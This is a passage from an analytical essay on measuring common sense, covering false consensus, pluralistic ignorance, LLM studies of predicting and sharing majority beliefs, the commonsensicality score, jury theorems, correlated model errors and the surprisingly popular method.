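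The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that some of this is sensible, because one's own choice is evidence about other people's. If someone initially considers every share of people who would agree, from 0 to 100 percent, equally likely, their best estimate of that share becomes two thirds if they agree themselves and one third if they refuse. The students' estimates were about this far apart. But students know more about one another than this calculation assumes. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement also found in 1994 that people gave their own answer too much weight even when they could see the answers of others.

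The two errors can occur together. In the climate survey, 69 percent of people were willing to contribute, but the average estimate of that share was 43 percent. If, for illustration, the willing had estimated 50 percent and the unwilling 27 percent, the average would be 43 percent, and the willing would have given the higher estimate, as the false consensus effect predicts.

### Two targets

A tester could ask a model to predict either of these numbers. The answer to "How many people are willing?" is 69 percent, and the answer to "How many do people think are willing?" is 43 percent. A typical person would answer the first question with 43 percent, which is 26 points too low, so a model cannot answer that question both correctly and as a typical person would.

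The prediction standard uses the first number. The second is also useful, since a campaigner who wants to correct the misperception needs both, and the surprisingly popular method uses gaps between two such numbers to look for true answers. A tester has to state which number the model should predict, because otherwise the model may lose marks for correctly answering the other question.

Powdthavee and Geiger tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on the second. For each of the 125 countries, they asked the models to estimate the share of compatriots that respondents thought would contribute. They varied the background information in eight steps. The table gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points, for two of them.

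| | Country's name only | Name and actual share willing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The true figure helped two of the models and misled the other two. GPT-4o mini and Gemini relied on it too heavily, as if people had a fairly good idea of what others think. When these two models were given all the background information, their estimates implied that people underestimate one another by about 15 points. The real gap averaged 28.7 points across countries, and Claude's estimates implied a gap of 27.3.

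The errors in the first column are less impressive than they look. A statistical regression on the same background information explained 59 percent of the variation between countries and was off by 4.8 points on average. These two figures suggest that predicting the worldwide average for every country would be off by about 4.8 / √0.41, or 7.5 points. Given only a country's name, therefore, Claude and Llama apparently could estimate how pessimistic people are in general but could predict little of how pessimism differs between countries. Given the full information, Claude did about as well as the regression. All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and those where fewer people use the internet.

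The models may have seen the survey's results in training, because researchers published them in early 2024. Powdthavee and Geiger checked for this by putting poor countries' names on rich countries' data and vice versa. The errors changed by less than a point, which suggests the models were not recalling a number for each name. But when Powdthavee and Geiger replaced high shares of willing people with low ones and low with high, Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, so it is unclear what its estimates depended on.

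### Models inside the group

Powdthavee and Geiger's models estimated other people's misperceptions. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put models in the position of the people who hold such misperceptions. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents running on the same model discussed a proposal, such as a neighbourhood association's plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. Before the discussion, YS gave 16 agents private reasons to oppose the proposal and gave the other four agents reasons to support it.

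Across eight models, 64 to 94 percent of the opponents did not oppose the plan in public. A program classified their remarks by searching for words such as "concerns" and "reasonable", and it counted neutral remarks as conforming. It still understated conformity by about 12 points compared with human judgements.

For three of the models, YS privately asked agents who opposed the plan, after the discussion, what share of the group was against it. The true figure was 80 percent. Agents running on GPT-4o mini estimated 66 percent on average, those on GPT-4o 49 percent and those on Kimi-K2.7 42 percent. The last two groups mistook a large majority for a minority, as people did in the climate survey.

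These underestimates do not show that the models reasoned badly. The agents had just heard a discussion in which few speakers objected, and a person with the same evidence would probably also have guessed too low. Opponents also read in YS's standard instructions that most others seemed to support the plan, so their estimates may partly repeat that statement. The instructions probably do not explain all the conformity, because 52 to 92 percent of opponents still conformed when YS removed both the statement and the instruction to fit in.

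The agents' response to new information is harder to explain. In one version, an agent told the whole group that 80 percent of them had opposed the plan in an anonymous poll. Like Betty's joint email, this should have made the opposition common knowledge. Among GPT-4o's agents, public opposition rose by more than 30 points in 25 percent of the scenarios, compared with 64 percent when the agent said only that several people privately shared its concerns. Among Kimi-K2.7's agents, it never rose that much in either version. People can respond strongly to such news. When Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues told Saudi men how many of their peers supported women working outside the home, more of the men signed their wives up for a job-matching service.

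### Models in coordination games

Agents that cannot communicate have to predict one another's choices to coordinate, so coordination games test a model's predictions through its own choices. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. The table shows the index for the Nottingham questions, on which random choice would score about 1.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
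|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more when they had a reason to agree. The models agreed about equally under all three instructions, which suggests that most of their agreement came from similarity rather than from predicting a partner's answer. Each model answered every question 90 times, and copies of the same model tend to give the same answer. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from different families, people coordinated clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions. This comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the standard prompt told them that their partner was another language model, whereas the people were matching other people.

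One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When they had to coordinate, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. Aharon and colleagues then advised the models to choose an option unlike the others, and they mostly switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. This raised their coordination index to 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, but a model paired with a person would usually have failed to coordinate.

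The models sometimes had the knowledge they needed. On the question about times of the week, they split between two answers until a prompt told them that they and their human partner were both from Nottingham. Then nearly all chose Saturday night, and their index rose to 4.74. Longer reasoning did not have this effect. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option, even though the options were in random order.

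In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models play two-player games and told them that their partner was a copy of themselves. A score of 1 is the best joint result, −1 is the worst, and 0 is what the players get in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. Several smaller open models did well when the players had to make the same choice but scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose differently, because both copies tended to choose the same thing.

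"My partner will do what I would do" is a good rule for matching a copy of oneself, but applying it to other people produces the false consensus effect. A model that followed this rule and rejected the rattlesnake myth would predict that the nurses reject the myth too.

### The anthropologist objection

One objection to the prediction standard is that it measures knowledge about a community's common sense, which an outsider can acquire by study. Evans-Pritchard did not believe in witchcraft, but he could have predicted that a Zande potter would blame it for a pot that cracked despite every precaution. He would have done well on a test of what most Zande believe, yet it would be odd to say that he had Zande common sense. A language model may be the same kind of outsider. Aharon and colleagues hold that models "do not intrinsically participate in culture" and only reflect what their training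 data contain.

Williams (2021), in *Publicity and Common Commitment to Believe*, illustrates the difference between knowing what others take for granted and taking it for granted oneself. Two drivers approach each other on a road, and both take for granted that it is dry. They use this assumption to decide what to do. An observer at an upper window, who can see a flash flood coming, knows what the drivers assume and can explain why they keep going, but does not share their assumption.

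The objection is right about what the score measures, but for many purposes the person at the window has more useful knowledge. Only someone who knows about both the flood and the drivers' assumption can see that the drivers need a warning.

An outsider can also take part in a community's life without sharing its beliefs. Stalnaker allows for this by defining common ground in terms of what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. Evans-Pritchard ran his household by the decisions of the Zande poison oracle and reported that this was as satisfactory a way of managing his affairs as any other he knew.

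He could do this because he used what he knew about the Zande when he dealt with them. A high score for predicting beliefs does not show that a model would use its knowledge in this way. Even people who can work out what others know often fail to do so when they speak. Kutlak and colleagues report that some psychologists compare this ability to a fancy espresso machine that its owner seldom uses. To test whether a model uses the ability, a tester could ask for a leaflet on snakebites for emergency staff without mentioning the myth. A model that can predict what the nurses believe, and uses that knowledge, would tell them without being asked that an adult snake's bite is at least as dangerous as a young one's.

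## A score that combines agreement and prediction

In 2024 Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts published a measure of common sense that requires people both to share the majority view and to know what that view is. Evans-Pritchard would not get full marks, because he knew what the Zande believed without believing it himself. Nor would the eight people who dislike their office's Monday meeting, because they hold the majority view without knowing it. Nguyen later joined Whiting and Watts to apply the measure to language models, using the human answers they had already collected.

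### The statements and the people

Whiting and Watts took their 4,407 statements from seven sources. According to Liu's (2024) slides, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, someone had judged each statement to be self-evident, or at least plausible enough to use in persuading others.

| Source | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 290 | "Children should not be taught to be ashamed of their own skin color" |
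| Political campaign emails | 668 | "Abolish the police is an extreme stance taken by democrats" |
| ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge for AI | 581 | "A ball is round" |
| ATOMIC, a similar collection about motives and reactions | 697 | "If max accepts the job then max intends to to be employed" |
| Aphorisms from books | 709 | "A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone" |
| Sentences that online participants completed | 630 | "If alex sees a bat he will poke the bat" |
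| Statements that participants wrote about a given subject | 832 | "5 is a lot bigger than 1" |

In September 2022, the researchers recruited 2,141 people on Mechanical Turk. They kept the 2,046 who said they had answered honestly and also took two other tests, one of reading emotions from people's eyes and one of careful reasoning. The average age was 44, about 62 percent had at least a four-year college degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about two to one. These participants gave 102,300 pairs of answers, each with a person's own view of a statement and their prediction of the majority view.

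### Scoring a statement

If p is the share of people who agree with a statement, its scores are

consensus = 2 × |p − ½|

awareness = share of people who correctly predict the majority answer

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is 0 when people split evenly on a statement and 1 when they all accept it or all reject it.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the score with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed (86 percent) and 21 predicted that most others would agree (95 percent). Consensus is 2 × (19/22 − 0.50), or 0.73, and awareness is 0.95. The statement's commonsensicality is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83 percent.

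They also calculated the score for a population of silicon samples from GPT-3.5. In that population, 95 percent agree with the statement, but only 40 percent predict that most others would. Consensus is higher than in the real population, at 0.90, but awareness is lower, at 0.40, so the score is √(0.90 × 0.40), or 60 percent.

Liu explains that the formula uses a geometric mean because a statement should count as common sense only if both of its scores are high. An ordinary average would let a high score make up for a low one. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", with 12 of 21 people agreeing, consensus is only 0.14. If everyone had correctly predicted the majority answer, an ordinary average would give the statement 0.57, while the geometric mean would give it 0.38. A statement on which people split evenly scores zero however well they predict the majority answer, which seems right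 for a measure of shared belief.

However, using the lower of the two scores instead of the geometric mean would also require both to be high, and it would sometimes rank statements differently. A statement with a consensus of 0.50 and an awareness of 1.00 has a higher geometric mean than one with 0.60 and 0.70, but a lower minimum. Small differences in commonsensicality therefore partly reflect the choice of formula.

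The median statement scored 70 percent. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in National Affairs' *Who Knows*, simple factual claims about the everyday physical world tend to score higher. Facts scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on average. Statements about technology, natural science and geography scored higher than those about philosophy, social science and religion. Statements that people wrote when asked for common sense scored higher than those from sources written to persuade, such as campaign emails.

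### How many people share how many beliefs

Many statements can each score highly without the same people accepting all of them, so Whiting and Watts introduced a second measure, pq common sense. A population has it, for given values of p and q, if at least a fraction p of its members all give the same responses to at least a fraction q of the statements. For example, if three people judge three statements and the largest match is two people agreeing on two statements, the group has pq common sense with p and q both equal to two thirds.

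Measuring this directly would require every participant to rate every statement, or about 9 million pairs of answers, and the survey had collected about 1 percent of them. According to *Commonsensicality*, an article from Whiting and Watts's laboratory, CSSLab, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the rest from what they knew about the people and the statements. They then searched for groups of people with matching beliefs, using 50 statements that ranged from widely shared to divisive.

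They found very little collective common sense. Only about 8 percent of people shared a quarter of the statements, and almost nobody shared half. Liu reports that even these figures are probably too high, partly because the statistical model tended to overestimate agreement.

In Penn Today, Whiting concludes that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own". This is compatible with a great deal of agreement. Imagine a population in which everyone gives the most common response to each statement 82 percent of the time, independently of their other responses. A quarter of 50 statements is about 13, and the share of people who give the most common response to all of a particular 13 is

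0.82¹³ ≈ 0.08

For 25 statements, the share is below 1 percent. Both figures resemble those from the survey, but the comparison is rough because Whiting and Watts searched for the best-matching groups instead of fixing the statements in advance. Yet any two members of this imaginary population would give the same response to at least 67 percent of the statements (0.82²), so two people can agree about most things even when few people share a long list of beliefs.

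### Scoring a person or a model

A respondent's commonsensicality is again a geometric mean, this time of how often their own answers match the majority (the consensus score) and how often their predictions do (the awareness score):

commonsensicality = √(consensus score × awareness score)

GPT-5's scores of 71.9 and 79.6 percent combine to 75.7. The median person scored 79.4. An appendix table in Nguyen and colleagues' paper mistakenly lists the human median as 70.1, which is the median for statements.

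Age, gender, education and political views made little difference to people's scores. People who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes tended to score higher, as did people with better results on the reasoning test.

Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the human median. The best, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3, higher than 64.5 percent of people. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model in early 2024, scored 75.4, higher than about a third of them.

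Larger models generally scored higher, by an average of 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in parameters across 23 models in six families (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4). But there were large exceptions. LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, scored 75.0 with 7 billion parameters, 46.5 with 13 billion and 63.5 with 70 billion. Google's Flan-T5-XXL, a 2022 model with 11 billion parameters, scored 80.4, slightly more than Falcon-180B, which is 16 times its size.

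Nguyen and colleagues also compared the scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where users put a question to two models and choose the better reply. For the 24 models with a rating, the correlation was 0.22 and not statistically significant. With so few models, the confidence interval is wide (−0.21 to 0.57), so the result does not rule out a moderate relationship between this kind of common sense and users' preferences.

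People have an advantage over models because their own votes help determine the majority they are scored against. To measure this advantage, Nguyen and colleagues added each model's vote to the human votes and recalculated that model's scores. Combined scores rose by 1 to 2 points, and the ranking hardly changed. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 rose from 78.4 to 79.7, which put it just above the human median.

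The newest model in the study is GPT-5, from August 2025. The others date from October 2022 to June 2024. These results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would score, and the trend with model size is a poor basis for guessing, since GPT-5 scored lower than two versions of GPT-4 from 2024.

### What a respondent gets for always saying yes

Someone who answered "yes" to every question would be right whenever the majority agreed with the statement. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often the majority agreed, but the results of two of the weakest models allow a good estimate.

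If one respondent always says yes and another always says no, exactly one of them is right about each statement, so their scores add up to 100 percent on every type of statement. The scores of Falcon-7B and Flan-T5-Small, two small open models, add up to very close to 100 percent on each type.

| Statements | Falcon-7B | Flan-T5-Small | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3 | 34.2 | 100.5 |
| Facts | 72.6 | 28.0 | 100.6 |
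| Opinions | 62.7 | 37.7 | 100.4 |
| Knowledge | 76.3 | 24.1 | 100.4 |
| Reasoning | 60.3 | 40.3 | 100.6 |
| Figures of speech | 57.0 | 43.7 | 100.7 |

The simplest explanation is that Falcon-7B answered yes to almost everything and Flan-T5-Small answered no to almost everything. A third small model, Qwen2-0.5B, is within a point of Falcon-7B on every type of statement, so it probably answered yes throughout too. A model that always answered yes would therefore score about 66 percent overall, about 72 percent on facts and about 57 percent on figures of speech.

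Seven models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, which both scored about 61, scored at least two points lower than they would have by always answering yes. The median person scored only 13 points higher than that baseline. GPT-5's own opinions matched the majority 6 points more often than always answering yes would have.

It also helps explain why Claude 3 Haiku scored higher on figures of speech (69.2) than on facts (61.7). The model more likely answered no too often than understood metaphors better than plain statements. Answering no too often lowers the score less on figures of speech because people reject more of them.

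A tester could remove this problem by scoring the statements people accept separately from those they reject, then averaging the two scores. A model that always answers yes would then score 100 percent on the first group and zero on the second, for an average of 50 percent.

### Two questions with mostly one answer

On average, a model gave the same answer to both questions about 90 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues score both answers against the same majority, so identical answers are either both right or both wrong. The second question can therefore make a difference only on the remaining statements, where exactly one answer is right.

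For a typical model, then, the consensus and awareness scores can differ by at most about 10 points, and the combined score can differ from either by at most about 5. The type of mean hardly matters here, since GPT-5's ordinary average is only a tenth of a point higher than its geometric mean.

The small difference between the two scores can still be informative, as the results for OpenAI's models show.

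| | Consensus score | Awareness score | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 78.3 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 77.6 | 79.2 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, agreement with the majority fell by 6.4 points while prediction improved by 4.2 points. The combined score fell by about one point, which makes the two models look nearly the same. The separate scores are more useful for judging whether newer models understand people better or think more like them.

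The combined score also doesn't show whether a respondent agrees with the majority and predicts it correctly on the same statements. Suppose two people each agree with the majority on 80 of 100 statements and correctly predict it on 80, so both score 80 percent. One makes both kinds of mistake on the same 20 statements, and so holds 80 shared beliefs and knows that they are shared. The other makes the two kinds of mistake on different statements, and so holds only 60 beliefs that they know are shared. Nguyen and colleagues ask two questions because people need to know that others share the beliefs they rely on, so counting the statements on which a respondent both agrees with the majority and predicts it correctly would fit that purpose better.

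### What a low score means

A columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) took a public version of the test and scored 53 out of 100. Some statements were easy, such as "Glue is sticky". Others took more thought, such as one about whether it is silly to end a marriage because you do not love the person, and one required knowing the body temperature of cats. The column gives no reason to think its writer would struggle with everyday life.

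Of the 4,407 statements, 1,667 (38 percent) came from aphorisms, campaign emails and news articles. Whether someone accepts "Abolish the police is an extreme stance taken by democrats" depends on their politics, and the majority answer depends on how many Democrats rated it. A respondent can lose many marks on such statements without being wrong about anything.

The scores for different types of statement do not support blaming proverbs and slogans for GPT-5's low score. GPT-5 scored 76.1 on figures of speech and 75.6 on literal statements. On facts it scored 77.8, only about 5 points more than it would have earned by always answering yes. On figures of speech it beat that baseline by about 19 points.

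This surely understates GPT-5's knowledge of everyday facts. A better explanation may be that such models interpret general statements too strictly. Nguyen and colleagues let GPT-4o continue after its first word, and some of its explanations fit this idea. Asked about "People open a window when they feel hot", it sometimes answered no because some people use a fan or air conditioning instead, and sometimes answered yes but mentioned the same exceptions. The model apparently had the same information both times, and its answer depended on whether it treated the exceptions as a reason to disagree.

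Sometimes the first word did not match the explanation. In one reply to the aphorism "One must discard the prejudice that the truth must be something tangible", GPT-4o began with "No" and then wrote that it tended to agree. Nguyen and colleagues' method counts only the first word, so it records the reply as disagreement.

The instructions also matter. In the main test, Nguyen and colleagues gave the models no reason for the questions. In a check on three of the models, they told each one that it was an independent participant in an academic survey of commonsense beliefs and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear.

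| Commonsensicality | Original instructions | With the role explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.8 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 81.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues interpret their checks as suggesting that the models were answering for themselves, not guessing what the user believed. But the scores are sensitive to wording. With the role explained, GPT-4o would have tied for second among the 35 models instead of coming 18th, and scored above the human median instead of below it. GPT-3.5 would have scored worse than always answering yes. A claim that one of these models has less common sense than most people therefore holds only for a particular set of instructions.

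### The model as a crowd

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the models' silicon samples find the same statements commonsensical as people do. They calculated each statement's commonsensicality within a simulated population and correlated the results with the human scores. The best models, Falcon-180B, Flan-T5-XXL and Mixtral-8x7B, reached correlations of 0.41 to 0.43. GPT-4o reached 0.13.

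For comparison, they repeatedly divided the human sample into two random halves and correlated the scores from each. The average was 0.60. This makes the models look closer to people than they are, because each half contains only about 12 ratings per statement, while the models' scores are compared with the full 23. A standard formula for combining two halves puts the reliability of the full sample at

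2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

A model that gave every statement its true score in the population would have a correlation of about √0.75, or 0.87, with the full sample. The best models reached half that.

Part of the problem is that many models' probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so their simulated populations are nearly unanimous about almost everything. All 35 models combined explained 36 percent of the variation in the human scores, compared with 17 percent for the best single model.

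The simulated populations did better at reproducing broad patterns. Facts scored 6.2 points higher than opinions in Falcon-180B's population, compared with 9.4 points among people. Flan-T5-XXL's population was almost indistinguishable from people on this and five similar comparisons, such as physical versus social statements. Gemini Pro 1.0's population differed from people in two respects, with figures of speech scoring higher than literal statements and abstract statements scoring higher than everyday ones.

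A more basic weakness of these comparisons is that a statement's score does not depend on whether the population accepts or rejects it. If a simulated population rejected everything people accept and accepted everything they reject, by the same margins, and its members predicted one another as well as people do, every statement would have the same score in both populations and the correlation would be 1. The high scores for figures of speech in Gemini Pro 1.0's population could likewise mean that it firmly accepts some of them and firmly rejects others. To find out whether a model's population believes the same things as people, a tester has to compare the shares who agree with each statement.

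### Leaving out the truth

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left truth out of all these formulas. They cite how much people disagree about simple statements, and audits in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of a benchmark's answers. They argue that if people disagree this much about what is obvious, a high benchmark score shows only that a model resembles the benchmark's designer. In their view, assuming a fixed truth has given AI researchers "an illusion of success".

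The argument works for opinions, but it is weaker for the 1,602 statements that raters classified as facts. When people disagree about a fact, some of them are wrong. One of the researchers' examples of a factual statement, that Obama was the 24th president of the United States, is false. If most raters had accepted a statement like this, a model would have gained a mark by accepting it too.

The score penalizes a model for rejecting popular mistakes, but the penalty is small when such mistakes are rare. Suppose a test has 100 statements and the majority wrongly accepts five of them. One model rejects those five, agrees with the majority on the rest, and correctly predicts the majority opinion on every statement. It scores √(0.95 × 1.00), or 97.5 percent. A model that shares all five mistakes and predicts equally well scores 100 percent.

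A score that leaves out truth also cannot reward someone for changing their mind for good reasons. *Regarding the use of common sense when evaluating research claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, treats common sense as prior understanding that people should not abandon without good evidence. It criticises researchers who report findings that contradict common sense without addressing how much we would have to revise to accept them. On this view, a sensible person gives up a common belief when the evidence against it is strong. If they do so before most other people, their consensus score falls, then recovers once the majority agrees with them, even though neither their new answer nor the fact has changed.

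Nguyen and colleagues could reply that they measure a respondent's relation to a population, and that a tester who cares about truth can measure truth separately. This is a good solution for facts. A model that rejects the rattlesnake myth and predicts that most of the nurses believe it would then lose marks only for agreement.

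## When a majority is evidence of the truth

To score truth separately, a tester has to know which statements are true, and checking thousands of everyday statements one by one is slow. Counting votes is quicker. Social IQa, for example, took the majority answer of five people as the correct one. Whether a majority can stand in for the truth depends on how often individual people are right and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

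### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described a case in which majorities are reliable. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one is right does not change the probability that another is. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains.

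The probability that a group's majority is right comes from the same binomial sum as the risk of a wrong majority on a small panel. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, 23 voters reach a correct majority about 84 percent of the time, and 101 voters about 98 percent. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, those figures fall to about 16 and 2 percent. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, as with the rattlesnake myth, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

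The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. If no fact makes "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love" right or wrong, a large majority in favor of it is evidence only of what people think.

### Mistakes that people share

Voters can fail to be independent even if they never meet. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if one witness lies convincingly, many jurors will make the same mistake. A shared language, shared assumptions or a hot courtroom can have the same effect.

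Suppose people are right 70 percent of the time on four questions out of five. On the fifth, something misleads them and they are right only 20 percent of the time. Each person's overall accuracy is still 60 percent:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

A panel of 23 now gets about 98 percent of the ordinary questions right and almost none of the misleading ones, which makes about 78 percent overall. Even a crowd of millions could not do better than 80 percent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) prove a version of the theorem with a similarly modest conclusion, that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

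In this example, the misleading questions also produce larger majorities. People favor the wrong answer 80 to 20 on those questions, compared with 70 to 30 for the right answer on the others. A tester who accepted only the largest majorities would therefore keep only wrong answers.

### Panels of language models

Asking several language models is cheaper than asking 23 people, but models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of the excess is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more tempting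 than the others and might fool people as well.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that using a strong model's answers as the answer key makes weaker models look better than they are, because the key counts mistakes they share with the strong model as correct.

Correlated errors make a panel worth less than its size suggests. A formula from survey statistics expresses this as a number of independent votes:

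effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the errors of k voters have an average correlation of r, their votes are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

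The majority of the nine models was right on 72.0 percent of the items. Kohli estimates that a majority of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94 percent. The best single model got 71.8 percent, so the other eight added almost nothing. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

Kohli's "right" answer is the majority answer of 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity does not explain most of the result. The nine models were worth 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different task with a fixed answer key. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, based on ten answers per item, so people also share mistakes, but apparently fewer than the models do.

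*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a larger gap for forecasts. The errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 the paper cites for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. If two models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

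p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 1 percent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used simple classifiers to read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models, and found correlations of 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs across families. At those correlations, the two models in the example would both accept 4.2 percent and 3.3 percent of false claims, respectively. In the study itself, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A tester would usually gain more by choosing accurate models than by choosing unrelated ones.

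Gorbett and colleagues also show how to catch some shared errors without an answer key. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

Voting can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but it was often outvoted. Voting also can't help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

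Agreement between models is better evidence of the truth when a question has many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used one model to produce 12 candidate solutions to each reasoning problem, then chose among them by their agreement with other models. On one benchmark, the chosen answer was right 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for the first model's most frequent answer. Models that make unrelated mistakes in a long calculation seldom reach the same wrong number, so agreement is good evidence that the number is right. Agreement is weaker evidence for the yes-or-no statements in Nguyen and colleagues' collection, because everyone who is wrong about a statement gives the same wrong answer.

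### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to use people's beliefs about other people's answers to find the truth, even when most people are wrong. One of its questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most respondents said yes, probably because they knew Philadelphia as a large, historic city in the state.

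The tester asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will say yes. Suppose 65 percent say yes and expect 78 percent to do so, while the 35 percent who say no expect 70 percent to say yes. The average prediction is

0.65 × 78 + 0.35 × 70 ≈ 75 percent

"No" got 35 percent of the votes, more than the 25 percent people predicted, so the tester chooses "no" even though 65 percent voted "yes". This works because many of those who know that Harrisburg is the capital also realize that others will think it is Philadelphia, while those who think it is Philadelphia see little reason for anyone to disagree.

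Prelec and colleagues justify the rule with a model of two possible worlds. With numbers that fit this example, 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 percent would if it were not. People know these two percentages but are unsure which world they live in, so their predictions fall somewhere between them. The actual vote is 65 percent, so "yes" gets a smaller share than people predict on average. If Philadelphia were the capital, the vote would be 90 percent, and "yes" would get a larger share than predicted.

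Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking for predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions that have the same votes and the same confidence levels but different correct answers.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say it is the state capital | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
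| Average predicted share of yes answers | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The surprisingly popular answer is correct for both questions. Any rule that used only the first three rows would give the same answer to both questions, so it would get one of them wrong.

### Tests and failures

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The method made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting overall and 48 percent fewer on state capitals. The art results show how a majority vote can lose information that individual voters have. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional leaned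 towards a low price because most works are cheap, and the vote counted that shared reason once for each of them.

On general knowledge questions, the method made only 14 percent fewer errors. This was the only study that recruited respondents from Mechanical Turk, as Nguyen and colleagues did. The average prediction was between 40 and 60 percent for 81 percent of the questions, compared with 22 percent of questions in the other studies. People who find the prediction hard may answer "half". If 65 percent give a wrong answer and the average prediction is that 50 percent will, the wrong answer is surprisingly popular, so the method selects it.

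Pluralistic ignorance causes the same failure. If 73 percent of nurses believed the rattlesnake myth but expected only half of their colleagues to believe it, the method would endorse the myth. The method also needs respondents who have evidence for the truth. When the evidence available to everyone is misleading, the method can at best find the answer that fits that evidence. Someone who wants an answer to win can also cheat by predicting that few people will give it.

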